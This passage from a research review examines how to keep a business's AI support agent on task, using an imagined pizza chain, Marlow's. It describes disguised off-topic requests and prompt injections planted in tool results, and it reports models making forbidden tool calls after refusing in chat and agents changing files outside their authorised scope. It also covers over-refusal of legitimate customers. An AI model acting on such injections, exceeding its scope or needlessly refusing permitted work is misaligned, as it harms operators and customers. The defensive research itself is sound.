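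For Marlow's, these results suggest that a rule against writing code should be easier to enforce than a rule against giving advice on food allergies. Customers will ask about allergies as part of ordinary orders, so the assistant can't use the topic to decide when to stop.

### System prompts with many rules

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 14 system prompts based on real ones from the GPT Store and HuggingChat, a similar service, and added an instruction to stay on task to each. They tested models with 239 messages written by hand, some of which conflicted with the prompt, but none of which used technical tricks. In one test, a user asked a sales-email assistant to write to Apple's chief executive for help cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o declined because this was not a sales email, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the message.

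GPT-4o passed 65% of the handwritten tests, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, passed 83%. About half of the tests added a list of banned words to the prompt, so a model could stay on topic and still fail by using one of those words.

In another 504 tests, Mu and colleagues filled the conversation with 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, either translation or role-play, to see whether the model would carry on with it. GPT-4o passed 55% of the tests and o3-mini passed 82%. For a model the researchers had trained themselves, examples spread over several turns were generally more distracting than the same examples in one message. Kaya and colleagues saw something similar when they forged a chatbot's earlier replies. A model is more likely to continue a task it already appears to have been doing.

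The results for o3-mini are also evidence against the idea that reasoning generally makes models easier to divert. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was less consistent, doing much better than the company's standard model on the distracting examples (69% against 48%) but slightly worse on the handwritten tests (47% against 50%).

Models can also break rules when nobody is trying to make them. Mu and colleagues took the prompt for a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules about what to write in particular situations. All five models they tested did reasonably well with a few rules, but their pass rates fell toward zero as the number of rules grew. The real prompts they collected averaged 5.1 rules, so ordinary agents may have the same problem.

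### Results for newer models

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 models, including GPT 5.4 and a version of Claude Opus, on conflicts between a system prompt and a user. In some tests the user openly challenged the system prompt's rule, and in others the user made an ordinary-looking request that would break it. Average compliance with the system prompt was 85.8% for the open challenges and 83.1% for the indirect requests. GPT 5.4 had the highest compliance, at 99.2% and 97.0%, while Claude Opus scored 95.5% and 89.2%.

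The difference between direct and indirect requests in *IH-Benchmark* is in the same direction as in *OffTopicEval* but much smaller. This is partly because its indirect requests were not elaborately disguised, so the two results don't show how much models improved between 2025 and 2026. *IH-Benchmark* does show that models can comply at high rates without refusing everything. In its tests of staying on topic, they refused only 0.46% of requests that did not conflict with the system prompt.

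Images seem to make it harder for models to stay within their assigned task. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested models that process both text and images, and found that conflicting user requests could cut compliance with the system message roughly in half. Larger models usually followed instructions better on other tests, but this advantage disappeared when users contradicted the system message. The paper attributes the failures to models reacting to how a request is worded rather than to whether it conflicts with their instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's odd results in OffTopicEval are consistent with this explanation.

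### Refusals in text and in tool calls

All of these benchmarks judge what a model writes. Marlow's assistant can also issue refunds, and a model that declines a request in conversation may still carry it out with a tool. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens, using requests that were harmful rather than merely off-topic.

The benchmark had 2,304 prompts covering finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request came in three matched versions: an ordinary chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a message that also pressured the model with tools to comply. The tools could take actions such as placing trades, retrieving patient records or changing grades. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

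The main measure starts with the harmful requests that a model refused in chat. It then gives the share of those for which the same model made a forbidden tool call once it had tools:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to a forbidden tool call | The same, with added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
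| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made a forbidden tool call for about 150 of those 289. Llama refused almost the same share in chat but made fewer than half as many forbidden calls, so a model's refusals in chat poorly predict its actions. Adding pressure had much less effect than providing tools.

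Command R7B called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. This low rate is less reassuring because the model also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. An agent that rarely uses its tools will rarely misuse them, but it will also be less useful for legitimate requests such as refunds.

Explicit safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the share of refused requests that still led to a forbidden tool call for every model. The rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but Qwen's was still 39% with the reminders. A prompt that encouraged tool use raised Mistral's rate from 25% to 49%.

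To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations on harmful and harmless chat requests and used the average difference to measure each model's tendency to refuse. This refusal signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker signal predicted a forbidden call in all five. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 34% of forbidden calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models stopped calling tools at all. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the failure.

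The experiment's chat versions never mentioned tools, while the other versions asked the model to use particular ones. The wording and the available tools changed together, so the results can't separate their effects. The experiment also recorded tool calls without carrying them out, and it tested only open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the stronger closed models that many companies use.

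Despite these limits, the results give operators a good reason to test tools separately from chat. Even if its assistant refused a hundred requests in a chat-only test to refund a nonexistent order, Marlow's would still need to connect the refund tool to a test account and count the payments.

### Agents that exceed their scope without an attacker

An agent can also go beyond its task because nobody has made the limits clear. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (November 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which edit files and run commands for programmers, on 128 requests each. With the original wording, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with changes outside the authorised scope. When the researchers added a statement of what each request did and did not authorise, none of the tasks ended with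 such changes.

The statements also raised the share of tasks that ended in the right state, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved only from 21% to 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to memory files and was denied permission.

Clear limits were much less effective when they prevented an agent from reaching its goal. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 web tasks, each with and without limits on what the agent could do. Depending on the model, agents broke the limits in 13% to 66% of the restricted runs. More capable models were not reliably better at respecting them. Automatic checks alone found violations in 4% to 32% of these runs, and a judge that read the full record of each run found another 331 violations.

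The coding agents had no reason to exceed their scope once it was clear what the programmer wanted, but in *ScopeBench*, staying within the limits could mean failing the task. Marlow's assistant could face a similar conflict if its system prompt required it both to keep every customer happy and to refund only orders that arrived late or damaged.

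## Tests of instructions and filters that keep an agent on topic

Marlow's can't retrain the model it rents, but it controls the system prompt and the software around the model. It could reword the prompt, add a reminder to each customer's message, or filter the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers have tested each of these methods, and most reduce off-topic answers but usually also turn away some genuine customers.

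### Stricter system prompts

Explicit limits are the easiest defence to add. In the section-by-section test by Lei and colleagues, the rules for resisting manipulation had the largest effect on refusals of disguised requests in four of the five models; the exception was Llama-3.3 70B. These rules tell the agent to refuse requests to ignore its instructions and to discard unrelated requests bundled with legitimate ones. Adding them raised the refusal rate for disguised requests from 31% to 72% for Mistral 24B, from 8% to 25% for Microsoft's Phi-4, and from 4% to 21% for Gemma-3 27B.

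Adding the next section of the prompt, a stock refusal sentence, helped all five models a little more. Adding worked examples after it made four of the five worse at refusing disguised requests, so a longer prompt is not always stricter. The added rules also blocked some legitimate answers. Phi-4 accepted 96% of in-scope questions with only the opening section and 88% once the prompt included the stock refusal.

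A stricter prompt mainly helps against requests from the user. It does little against an instruction in a courier's note to issue a refund, because the assistant is allowed to issue refunds.

### Restating the policy or the question

Lei and colleagues suspected that a disguised request weakens the system prompt's influence because it is the last thing the model reads before answering. They tried adding a short instruction after every user message, in two versions:

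- P-ground tells the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt, and decide whether to answer.
- Q-ground tells the model to write the closest minimal version of the user's question, explain in a sentence whether it will answer, and then decide.

In both versions, the reply must start with a yes or no label. If a user hides a fraction problem inside a compliance audit, Q-ground should reduce the request to the fraction problem, which the model can more easily recognise as outside its job.

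These are the English results for five open models. The last column gives the change in OffTopicEval's combined score for accepting in-scope questions and refusing the rest:

| Model | Method | In-scope questions accepted | Disguised requests refused | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | P-ground | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% | +41.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Q-ground | 99.6% → 91.4% | 4.2% → 37.1% | +23.3 |
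| Qwen-3 30B | P-ground | 84.6% → 86.2% | 24.0% → 96.8% | +26.8 |
| Qwen-3 30B | Q-ground | 84.6% → 88.6% | 24.0% → 73.3% | +18.1 |
| Phi-4 15B | P-ground | 95.1% → 84.4% | 27.8% → 80.0% | +14.9 |
| Phi-4 15B | Q-ground | 95.1% → 90.8% | 27.8% → 75.1% | +16.7 |
| Mistral 24B | P-ground | 73.1% → 79.7% | 76.4% → 99.3% | +7.7 |
| Mistral 24B | Q-ground | 73.1% → 76.3% | 76.4% → 89.4% | +3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | P-ground | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% | −12.7 |
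| Gemma-3 27B | Q-ground | 73.7% → 92.7% | 18.2% → 19.5% | −6.4 |

P-ground adds only a few sentences but helps Llama greatly. If 50 of every 1,000 messages to Marlow's were disguised requests, an assistant built on Llama would answer about 48 of them without P-ground and 7 with it. It would also turn away about 16 genuine customers instead of 4. With P-ground, an assistant built on Gemma would turn away almost 600 of the 950 genuine customers. Q-ground hurt Gemma differently, cutting its refusals of plain out-of-scope requests from 94% to 64%.

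Closed models gained less. Both methods raised GPT-5's score by about 3 points. Its refusal rate for disguised requests rose from 63% to 75% with Q-ground and to 73% with P-ground, and it still accepted more than 98% of in-scope questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper Google model, P-ground cut acceptance of in-scope questions from 97% to 57% and lowered the score by 8.5 points. Q-ground raised its score by 3.7 points but cut acceptance to 82%.

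The same reminder can also have different effects in different languages. P-ground improved Mistral in English, but cut its acceptance of in-scope questions from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, because the paper's main results put Mistral's ordinary acceptance rate in Hindi at 49%, not 67%. An operator with Hindi-speaking customers would still need to test the reminder in Hindi.

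Some of the improvement may come from making the model commit to a yes-or-no answer rather than from the reminder itself. The disguised requests were also written without the reminder in mind, so the results don't show how well the reminder would work against someone trying to get around it.

Both methods are aimed at the user's messages. At Marlow's, the courier's note arrives in a tool result after the customer's message, so it would also come after the reminder. An operator could repeat the reminder after every tool result, but Lei and colleagues did not test this.

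### A filter trained on invented messages

A topic filter is a guardrail that checks whether a message belongs to the agent's job before the main model answers it. Training one normally takes examples of real messages, which a new assistant doesn't have. Chua and colleagues instead described what counts as off-topic, including edge cases such as very short or multilingual messages, and had GPT-4o write system prompts with on-topic and off-topic user messages for each. This produced more than 2 million pairs of system prompts and user messages, balanced between on-topic and off-topic.

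They used some of these pairs to train two small classifiers. Each takes a system prompt and a user message and estimates the probability that the message is off-topic for that prompt. One, a bi-encoder, converts the prompt and the message into separate numerical representations and compares them. The other, a cross-encoder, processes both as a single text. The operator chooses a threshold and blocks any message whose probability is above it. Because the system prompt is part of the input, the same classifier can work for a pizza chain and a bank without retraining.

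Two measures describe how well such a filter works:

precision = off-topic messages blocked / all messages blocked

recall = off-topic messages blocked / all off-topic messages.

Low precision means that many of the blocked messages were legitimate, and low recall means that many off-topic messages got through. Chua and colleagues compared several methods on 17,201 invented pairs that they had kept out of training:

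| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini classifying each message | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic requests, with no filter | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Measuring how similar the two texts are, with no training | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The filters do only slightly better than GPT-4o with instructions alone, but the difference matters to customers. If half the test messages were off-topic, these figures imply that GPT-4o refused about 6% of legitimate messages and the cross-encoder blocked about 1%.

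The classifiers did almost as well on pairs written by Llama 3.1 405B, with recall of 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder. They did worse on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, which the researchers paired with random system prompts. The cross-encoder's precision fell to 0.76 and its recall to 0.68, while the bi-encoder's fell to 0.84 and 0.82. An operator who chose between the two on the invented data alone would therefore have picked the one that did worse on JailbreakBench. The drop in precision may be partly due to how the test was built, because a harmless request paired with a random system prompt is usually off-topic too, and a filter is arguably right to block it. That explanation fits the lower recall less well.

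Both classifiers take about 0.03 seconds per message on one modest graphics processor, so customers would not notice the delay. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used the off-topic filter internally since September 2024, usually with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Chua and colleagues don't report its accuracy on real traffic. The filter classifies each message without the earlier conversation, so it could misclassify a reply like "yes, the second one".

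This filter addresses only the user. Even if Marlow's also ran it on couriers' notes, one about refunding an order would look on-topic.

### Off-topic messages written by people

Invented off-topic messages may be easier to catch than real ones. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA tested this in *CantTalkAboutThis*. They had a language model write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, such as banking and travel, and then add distractors, messages meant to draw the assistant off its subject. In one, a customer who has just booked a flight asks how to get a pilot's licence. For a harder test, two experts wrote 100 distractors for 20 banking conversations.

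GPT-4 Turbo deflected 74% of the distractors that GPT-4 wrote but only 53% of those the experts wrote. An NVIDIA model trained on the invented conversations deflected 99% of GPT-4's distractors and 75% of the experts'. A version trained on conversations from Mixtral, another language model, deflected 95% of the experts' distractors, but with lower precision (0.80 against 0.96).

The experts' distractors were usually closer to the agent's job. Two-thirds of the invented distractors were outside the allowed subjects, compared with a third of the experts'. The rest broke other rules, such as the required order of the conversation. Asking a flight-booking assistant to recommend a book is an abrupt change of subject, but a question about beaches near Miami is easy to mistake for part of the job if the user has just booked a flight there. Nearly all the models became easier to distract as conversations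 got longer.

The expert test covers only one field and was scored by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry", so a model that politely changed the subject without using such a phrase could have been marked as failing. Even so, the fall from 99% to 75% is a good reason to doubt that Chua and colleagues' filter would reach 0.99 with real customers.

A filter can instead read the main model's internal activations. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, recorded which features were active in each layer of Google's Gemma 2 models on in-scope text, then flagged messages that produced unusual sequences of features. This method needs no off-topic examples, but it too worked less well on requests close to the agent's job. With the smaller model, performance dropped sharply on a dataset of 150 narrow customer intents, because many of them activated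 the same features. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so an operator renting a closed model can't use it.

### Topic filters from large providers

NVIDIA used the invented conversations to train a filter that any operator can add. The filter reads the system prompt and the whole conversation, then labels the latest user message "on-topic" or "off-topic", according to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*. Reading the whole conversation should help with short replies that make sense only in context. NVIDIA recommends thorough testing outside the nine fields in the training data, which do not include restaurants. NVIDIA's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM* explains that the filter checks only what the user writes.

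Amazon's cloud business, AWS, instead lets an operator list up to 30 forbidden topics, each defined in at most 200 characters, and can check both questions and answers against them, according to *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*. AWS prohibits definitions such as "everything except medical information". Marlow's could therefore ban programming but not everything other than pizza, and a request for a poem would get through unless Marlow's had also banned poetry. A newer tier detects variations in wording better, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025).

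OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* filter uses a language model to judge whether each text falls within the operator's description of the agent's business, and to rate its confidence in that judgment. In the example, an online shop lists order status, returns, shipping and product questions, and the filter acts when the model's confidence reaches 0.7. Describing what is allowed suits a single-purpose agent better than listing forbidden topics, but the filter adds a language-model call for every message.

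These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, not independent tests. Mistakes in setting up a filter can also matter as much as its accuracy. A sample program in OpenAI's *Guardrails* is supposed to stop a support agent from doing maths homework, but its condition is backwards, so it would block every message except homework. The equivalent example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* is correct. Testing the faulty version with one genuine customer question would reveal the error.

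### Checking questions and checking answers

A filter on users' questions receives the same disguised request as the main model. Chema Alonso asked a comics assistant for COBOL code as part of choosing a comic. Because his message was partly about comics, a filter that measures relevance could easily have passed it. Chua and colleagues included some adversarial phrasing in their synthetic data but did not report a separate result for disguised requests.

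The agent's answer is often easier to judge than the customer's request. A Python program is easy to recognize whatever story the customer told to get it, and Marlow's never needs to send one. Checking the answer can also catch off-topic text caused by a planted review, so it offers some protection against both attackers. It won't stop a refund, because the tool may already have issued it by the time the final answer is ready. OpenAI offers separate checks on each tool call for that purpose.

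*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that searched each answer for a list of known secrets. It let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. The filter succeeded under ideal conditions, because it had a finite list to look for. Nobody can list every off-topic answer, but an operator can get part of the benefit by blocking recognisable formats such as program code.

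Results are more mixed when the check has to judge meaning. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a filter on 720 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which sounded alarming. The setups differed in when the filter read the answer:

| Setup | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Filter on questions only | 2.4% | 10.8% |
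| Clear cases decided from the question, answers checked for doubtful ones | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| The same, with the answer check turned off | 6.5% | 1.6% |

The last two rows show that the answer check contributed little to the third setup. It was needed for only 8% of requests and blocked 13 answers, of which 7 were harmful and 6 were fine. Most of the improvement for harmless requests came from blocking a question only when the filter was very confident. The test used harmful requests rather than off-topic ones, and they weren't disguised to fit an agent's job. Reading the answer should help most with disguised requests.

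Answer checks also add delay and cost money. The filter runs after the model has written the program, so Marlow's has paid for the tokens even though the customer gets nothing. A question check saves that money only if it finishes before the model starts. OpenAI's software runs the check and the model at the same time by default, which is faster, but the model may already have used tokens or called tools by the time the check blocks the question.

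The delay can be severe if every check is a language-model call. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security system in which each approved request needed three calls in a row, to check the input, produce the answer and check the output. The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is longer than most customers would wait for a chatbot to answer a simple question. The system caught 94.5% of 200 injections, up from 25%, and wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless inputs. A typical chatbot would probably slow down by a much smaller factor, because the unprotected version of this system made only one very short call.

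### Why an accurate filter can block mostly customers

Suppose Marlow's becomes much bigger and receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 1% are out of scope. It installs a filter that catches 95% of out-of-scope messages and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones. All these figures are illustrative:

1,000 out-of-scope messages × 95% = 950 misuses stopped

99,000 legitimate messages × 2% = 1,980 customers blocked.

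About two-thirds of the messages the filter blocks come from genuine customers, even though it is right about 98% of the time. Legitimate messages outnumber misuses by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on them produces more mistakes than there are misuses to catch. Chua and colleagues' cross-encoder has a precision of 0.99 on a balanced test, but with the same error rates at Marlow's, its precision would fall to about 0.5 for the same reason.

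If 5% of messages were out of scope, the illustrative filter would stop 4,750 misuses and block 1,900 customers, a much better ratio. An operator therefore needs to estimate what share of its traffic is off topic before choosing a filter.

The filter may also cost Marlow's more than it saves. At the earlier price of two cents for a program of 2,000 tokens, stopping 950 of them saves $19 a day. If just 1% of the 1,980 blocked customers gave up on a $20 order, Marlow's would lose about $400 in sales. Marlow's would do better with a higher threshold that blocked only 0.2% of legitimate messages, or 198 a day, even if the filter caught only 70% of the misuse. A stricter setting makes more sense for requests where a wrong answer could hurt someone, such as advice about a severe food allergy.

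## Tests of training that makes models rank instructions or do only one task

Prompts and filters don't change the model. A developer such as OpenAI can also train a model to rank instructions by who wrote them, which helps every operator that pays to use it. An operator that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can go further and train it to do only one job.

### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that prompt injection works because models often give an operator's system prompt no more priority than text from users and third parties. They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool results last. OpenAI has since split the top level in two, so its own rules outrank those of a developer such as Marlow's.

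A model trained this way should still do most of what users ask. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranked instruction "aligned" if it fits the rules and goals of higher-ranked instructions, and "misaligned" otherwise. In their example of a chatbot that sells cars, a request to speak Spanish is aligned and an order to sell a car for $1 is misaligned. A request to explain the Navier-Stokes equation is also misaligned because it has nothing to do with cars, even though it breaks no stated rule. A request for Python at Marlow's is misaligned for the same reason. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can, and otherwise refuse.

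To make aligned training examples, the researchers had a language model write requests with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split them up. They put some parts in the system message and others in the user message, then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the operator.

For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never read them. They produced the right answers differently for each kind of task:

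- For open-ended chatbots, a language model wrote system prompts with rules, such as never giving legal advice, and user messages meant to break those rules. The right answer kept the rule, or was a refusal if nothing else was possible.
- For fixed tasks, such as finding the verbs in a text, the researchers temporarily told a model to treat any commands in the text as more text. They discarded the answers where the injection worked anyway, and trained on the rest without the extra instruction.
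- For web browsing, they trained a second model to plant distracting instructions in search results. The right answer was the one the model would have given without them.

Wallace and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version that had only the ordinary training. Resistance improved by up to 63% on attacks like those in the training data and by up to 34% on kinds they had deliberately left out, including jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well than training. The trained model did about as well as before on general tests, but it more often refused harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. They give no separate result for plain off-topic requests like the Navier-Stokes one, so the experiment is better evidence about resisting attacks than about staying on task.

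### Training against an attacker that adapts

OpenAI later applied the idea to a much stronger model, GPT-5 Mini. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. A model can learn to fool a language model that grades its answers, so they chose tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word.

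An attacker model without safety guardrails wrote the conflicting messages. It tested each message on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised it based on the result, so the attacks became harder as GPT-5 Mini improved. The researchers also included tasks where refusing was wrong, such as revealing a password that the operator had described as not confidential.

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
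|---|---|---|
| Average resistance across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Following the developer when a user disagrees | 83% | 95% |
| Handwritten tests by Mu and colleagues | 82% | 89% |
| Resisting injections in OpenAI's internal agent test | 44% | 100% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score was measured on a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and keep refining their attempts, with bounties for success. These testers succeeded on 36% of tasks against the original model and 12% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the trained model (52 against 33). Adding a second model to check answers reduced the 12% to 7%.

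Training without the tasks where refusing was wrong raised average resistance slightly, but helpfulness on OpenAI's safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61. An operator that adopted this stricter version would probably turn away more customers.

Training also changes whether operators' own prompt-based defences help. Repeating the higher-ranked instructions after the user's message, much as Lei and colleagues did with P-ground, made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust. In the trained model, such additions reduced capability more than they improved robustness, and some made both worse. An operator should therefore retest its reminders when it switches models.

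Other projects have changed the method or the ranking. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains a model to work out how its instructions relate before it answers. Guo and colleagues think its training data is more likely to cause unnecessary refusals and its fixed attacks are less demanding. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks instructions in five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily during training.

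Training models to follow the ranking more strictly also makes mislabelled text more dangerous. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), even ordinary chat data makes models give more weight to system and user messages than to tool results, so text with the wrong label gains influence it shouldn't have. The website plugins that let visitors forge operator messages had this problem, and a model that always followed operator messages would follow the forged ones too.

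### Conflicts between two tasks

Most of this training concerns the rules a model follows during a task rather than which task it does. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals, which are what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how. In a request to summarise a paper in three bullet points, the summary is the goal and the number of bullets is a constraint. They found that IH-Challenge and NVIDIA's HieraSuite training set contained conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals, which is the kind of conflict a customer creates by asking a pizza assistant for Python code.

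The researchers filled this gap with 9,544 artificial examples. In one, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user tells it to swap the upper- and lower-case letters in the system message. A short program carries out both instructions, which gives one right answer and one wrong answer for training. They measured the results on other benchmarks with

conflict resistance = score with a conflicting instruction / score without one.

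Training on these puzzles raised conflict resistance by 34 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19 points for Gemma 4 12B. Compared with training on part of HieraSuite alone, adding the puzzles to that part raised it by 18 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma. In one test, a shopping agent was looking up earbuds, and a product description contained an instruction to search for graphics processors. The model trained only on the HieraSuite examples ran the extra search, and the one trained on both sets did not.

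In every puzzle, the right answer treats the user's message as text to process, whereas Marlow's customers usually need the assistant to carry out the requests in their messages. The training doesn't seem to have taught the models to ignore users in general, since average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points. But the researchers did not test attacks designed to beat the trained models, so the gains may not hold against someone who keeps adjusting a request.

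### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign concentrate on planted text. *StruQ* (2024) keeps the operator's prompt and the data in separate parts of the input. Software marks the boundary with special delimiters and, as *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains, removes any copies of these delimiters from the data so that planted text can't imitate the boundary. Developers then train the model on inputs with instructions hidden in the data, using the loss

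L = −log p(y_w | x).

Here x is the input, including the planted instruction, and y_w is the correct answer to the operator's prompt. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to y_w.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that this training stopped nearly all handwritten attacks, but that attacks using software to optimise the planted text still succeeded more than half the time. The paper attributes this to the training loss, which rewards the right answer but does not directly penalise the one the attacker wants. A language model has so many possible answers that making the right one more likely may barely affect the attacker's, whereas in a classifier with a few labels, making one label more likely makes the others less likely.

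SecAlign therefore gives the model both answers. Suppose the prompt asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred answer y_w is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer y_l is about yoga. SecAlign uses an existing method called direct preference optimisation, with the loss

L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

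π_θ is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to it. The loss falls when the recipe gains probability relative to the yoga answer. Nobody has to rate the answers, because the right preference is always known.

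Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign models, and optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. But Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found a serious cost when they applied the method to Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test | Original model | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use tasks completed (AgentDojo) | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Attack success rate on those tasks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
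| Web tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success rate for instructions planted in ordinary text (SEP) | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Attack success rate for optimised injections | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo means little, because the agent hardly did anything. During training, the planted instruction always came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer.

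Meta-SecAlign puts about half the planted instructions at the beginning instead. It also takes both example answers from the original model rather than an older one, so that training changes the model's ordinary behaviour less. The jump from 59.8% to 84.5% occurred only with Llama 3.3 70B, and its cause is unclear. On the newer Qwen3.6-27B, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

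Commercial models did well on AgentDojo too, where attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro, but the rates on SEP were 53% and 75%. Ye and colleagues found a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. The SEP results are probably the better guide to whether a planted review could make Marlow's assistant add an unrelated paragraph.

Optimised injections still worked almost half the time against Meta-SecAlign 70B, although they require access to the model's parameters. The researchers acknowledge that prompt injection remains unsolved. The newer methods SecPO and SecOPD target stronger attacks, and SecOPD is meant for models that reason before they answer.

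### Why separating data doesn't keep customers on topic

Meta-SecAlign assumes that the user is honest and explicitly excludes direct injection and jailbreaks. Its training can therefore help protect Marlow's from the courier's note but not from a customer who asks for Python code, because the assistant has to follow customers' instructions to do its job.

Some agents can treat everything the user types as data. If a customer asked a Spanish translation tool for Python code, the tool would translate the request into Spanish. Wallace and colleagues also distinguish fixed tasks like translation from open-ended ones, and argue that a model doing a fixed task should never follow instructions in the user's text. A support assistant's job is more open-ended, so it has to decide which instructions fall within its job.

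Training a model to rank instructions teaches it whose instructions to follow when they conflict, but the model still has to notice the conflict. Disguising an off-topic request hides the conflict, and even GPT-5 answered many disguised requests in OffTopicEval. To refuse more of them, a model has to learn what the agent's job includes as well as to put the operator's instructions first.

### Jatmo and models that do one task

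Jatmo, a method from 2023, avoids competing instructions by fine-tuning a base model for a single task. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) expands the name as "Jack of All Trades, Master of One". A base model can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions, so if the task is summarising reviews, the fine-tuned model should treat a command hidden in a review as more text to summarise.

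*SecAlign* describes removing a model's ability to follow instructions as promising against handwritten injections but not against optimised ones. Some inputs may therefore still redirect a model trained this way.

Training such a model can take fairly little computing power. The 2025 paper fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters on consumer-grade graphics processors, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. The larger drawback is that the operator needs a separate model for each task. Marlow's could use one to sort couriers' notes into "late", "damaged" and "no problem", but it would need something more flexible to discuss a refund with an annoyed customer.

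### Training a general model to refuse everything else

An operator can instead keep a model's ability to follow instructions but limit which ones it accepts. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared ways to do this on open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model examples of tasks to accept and tasks to reject, usually 2,048 of each.

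Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to answer the accepted tasks and write "I cannot answer that" for the rest. Preference training used the same pairs of answers with SecAlign's loss. The probe was a small classifier trained on the unchanged model's internal activations to decide whether to accept each request.

Circuit breakers work by disrupting the model's internal representations. The training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

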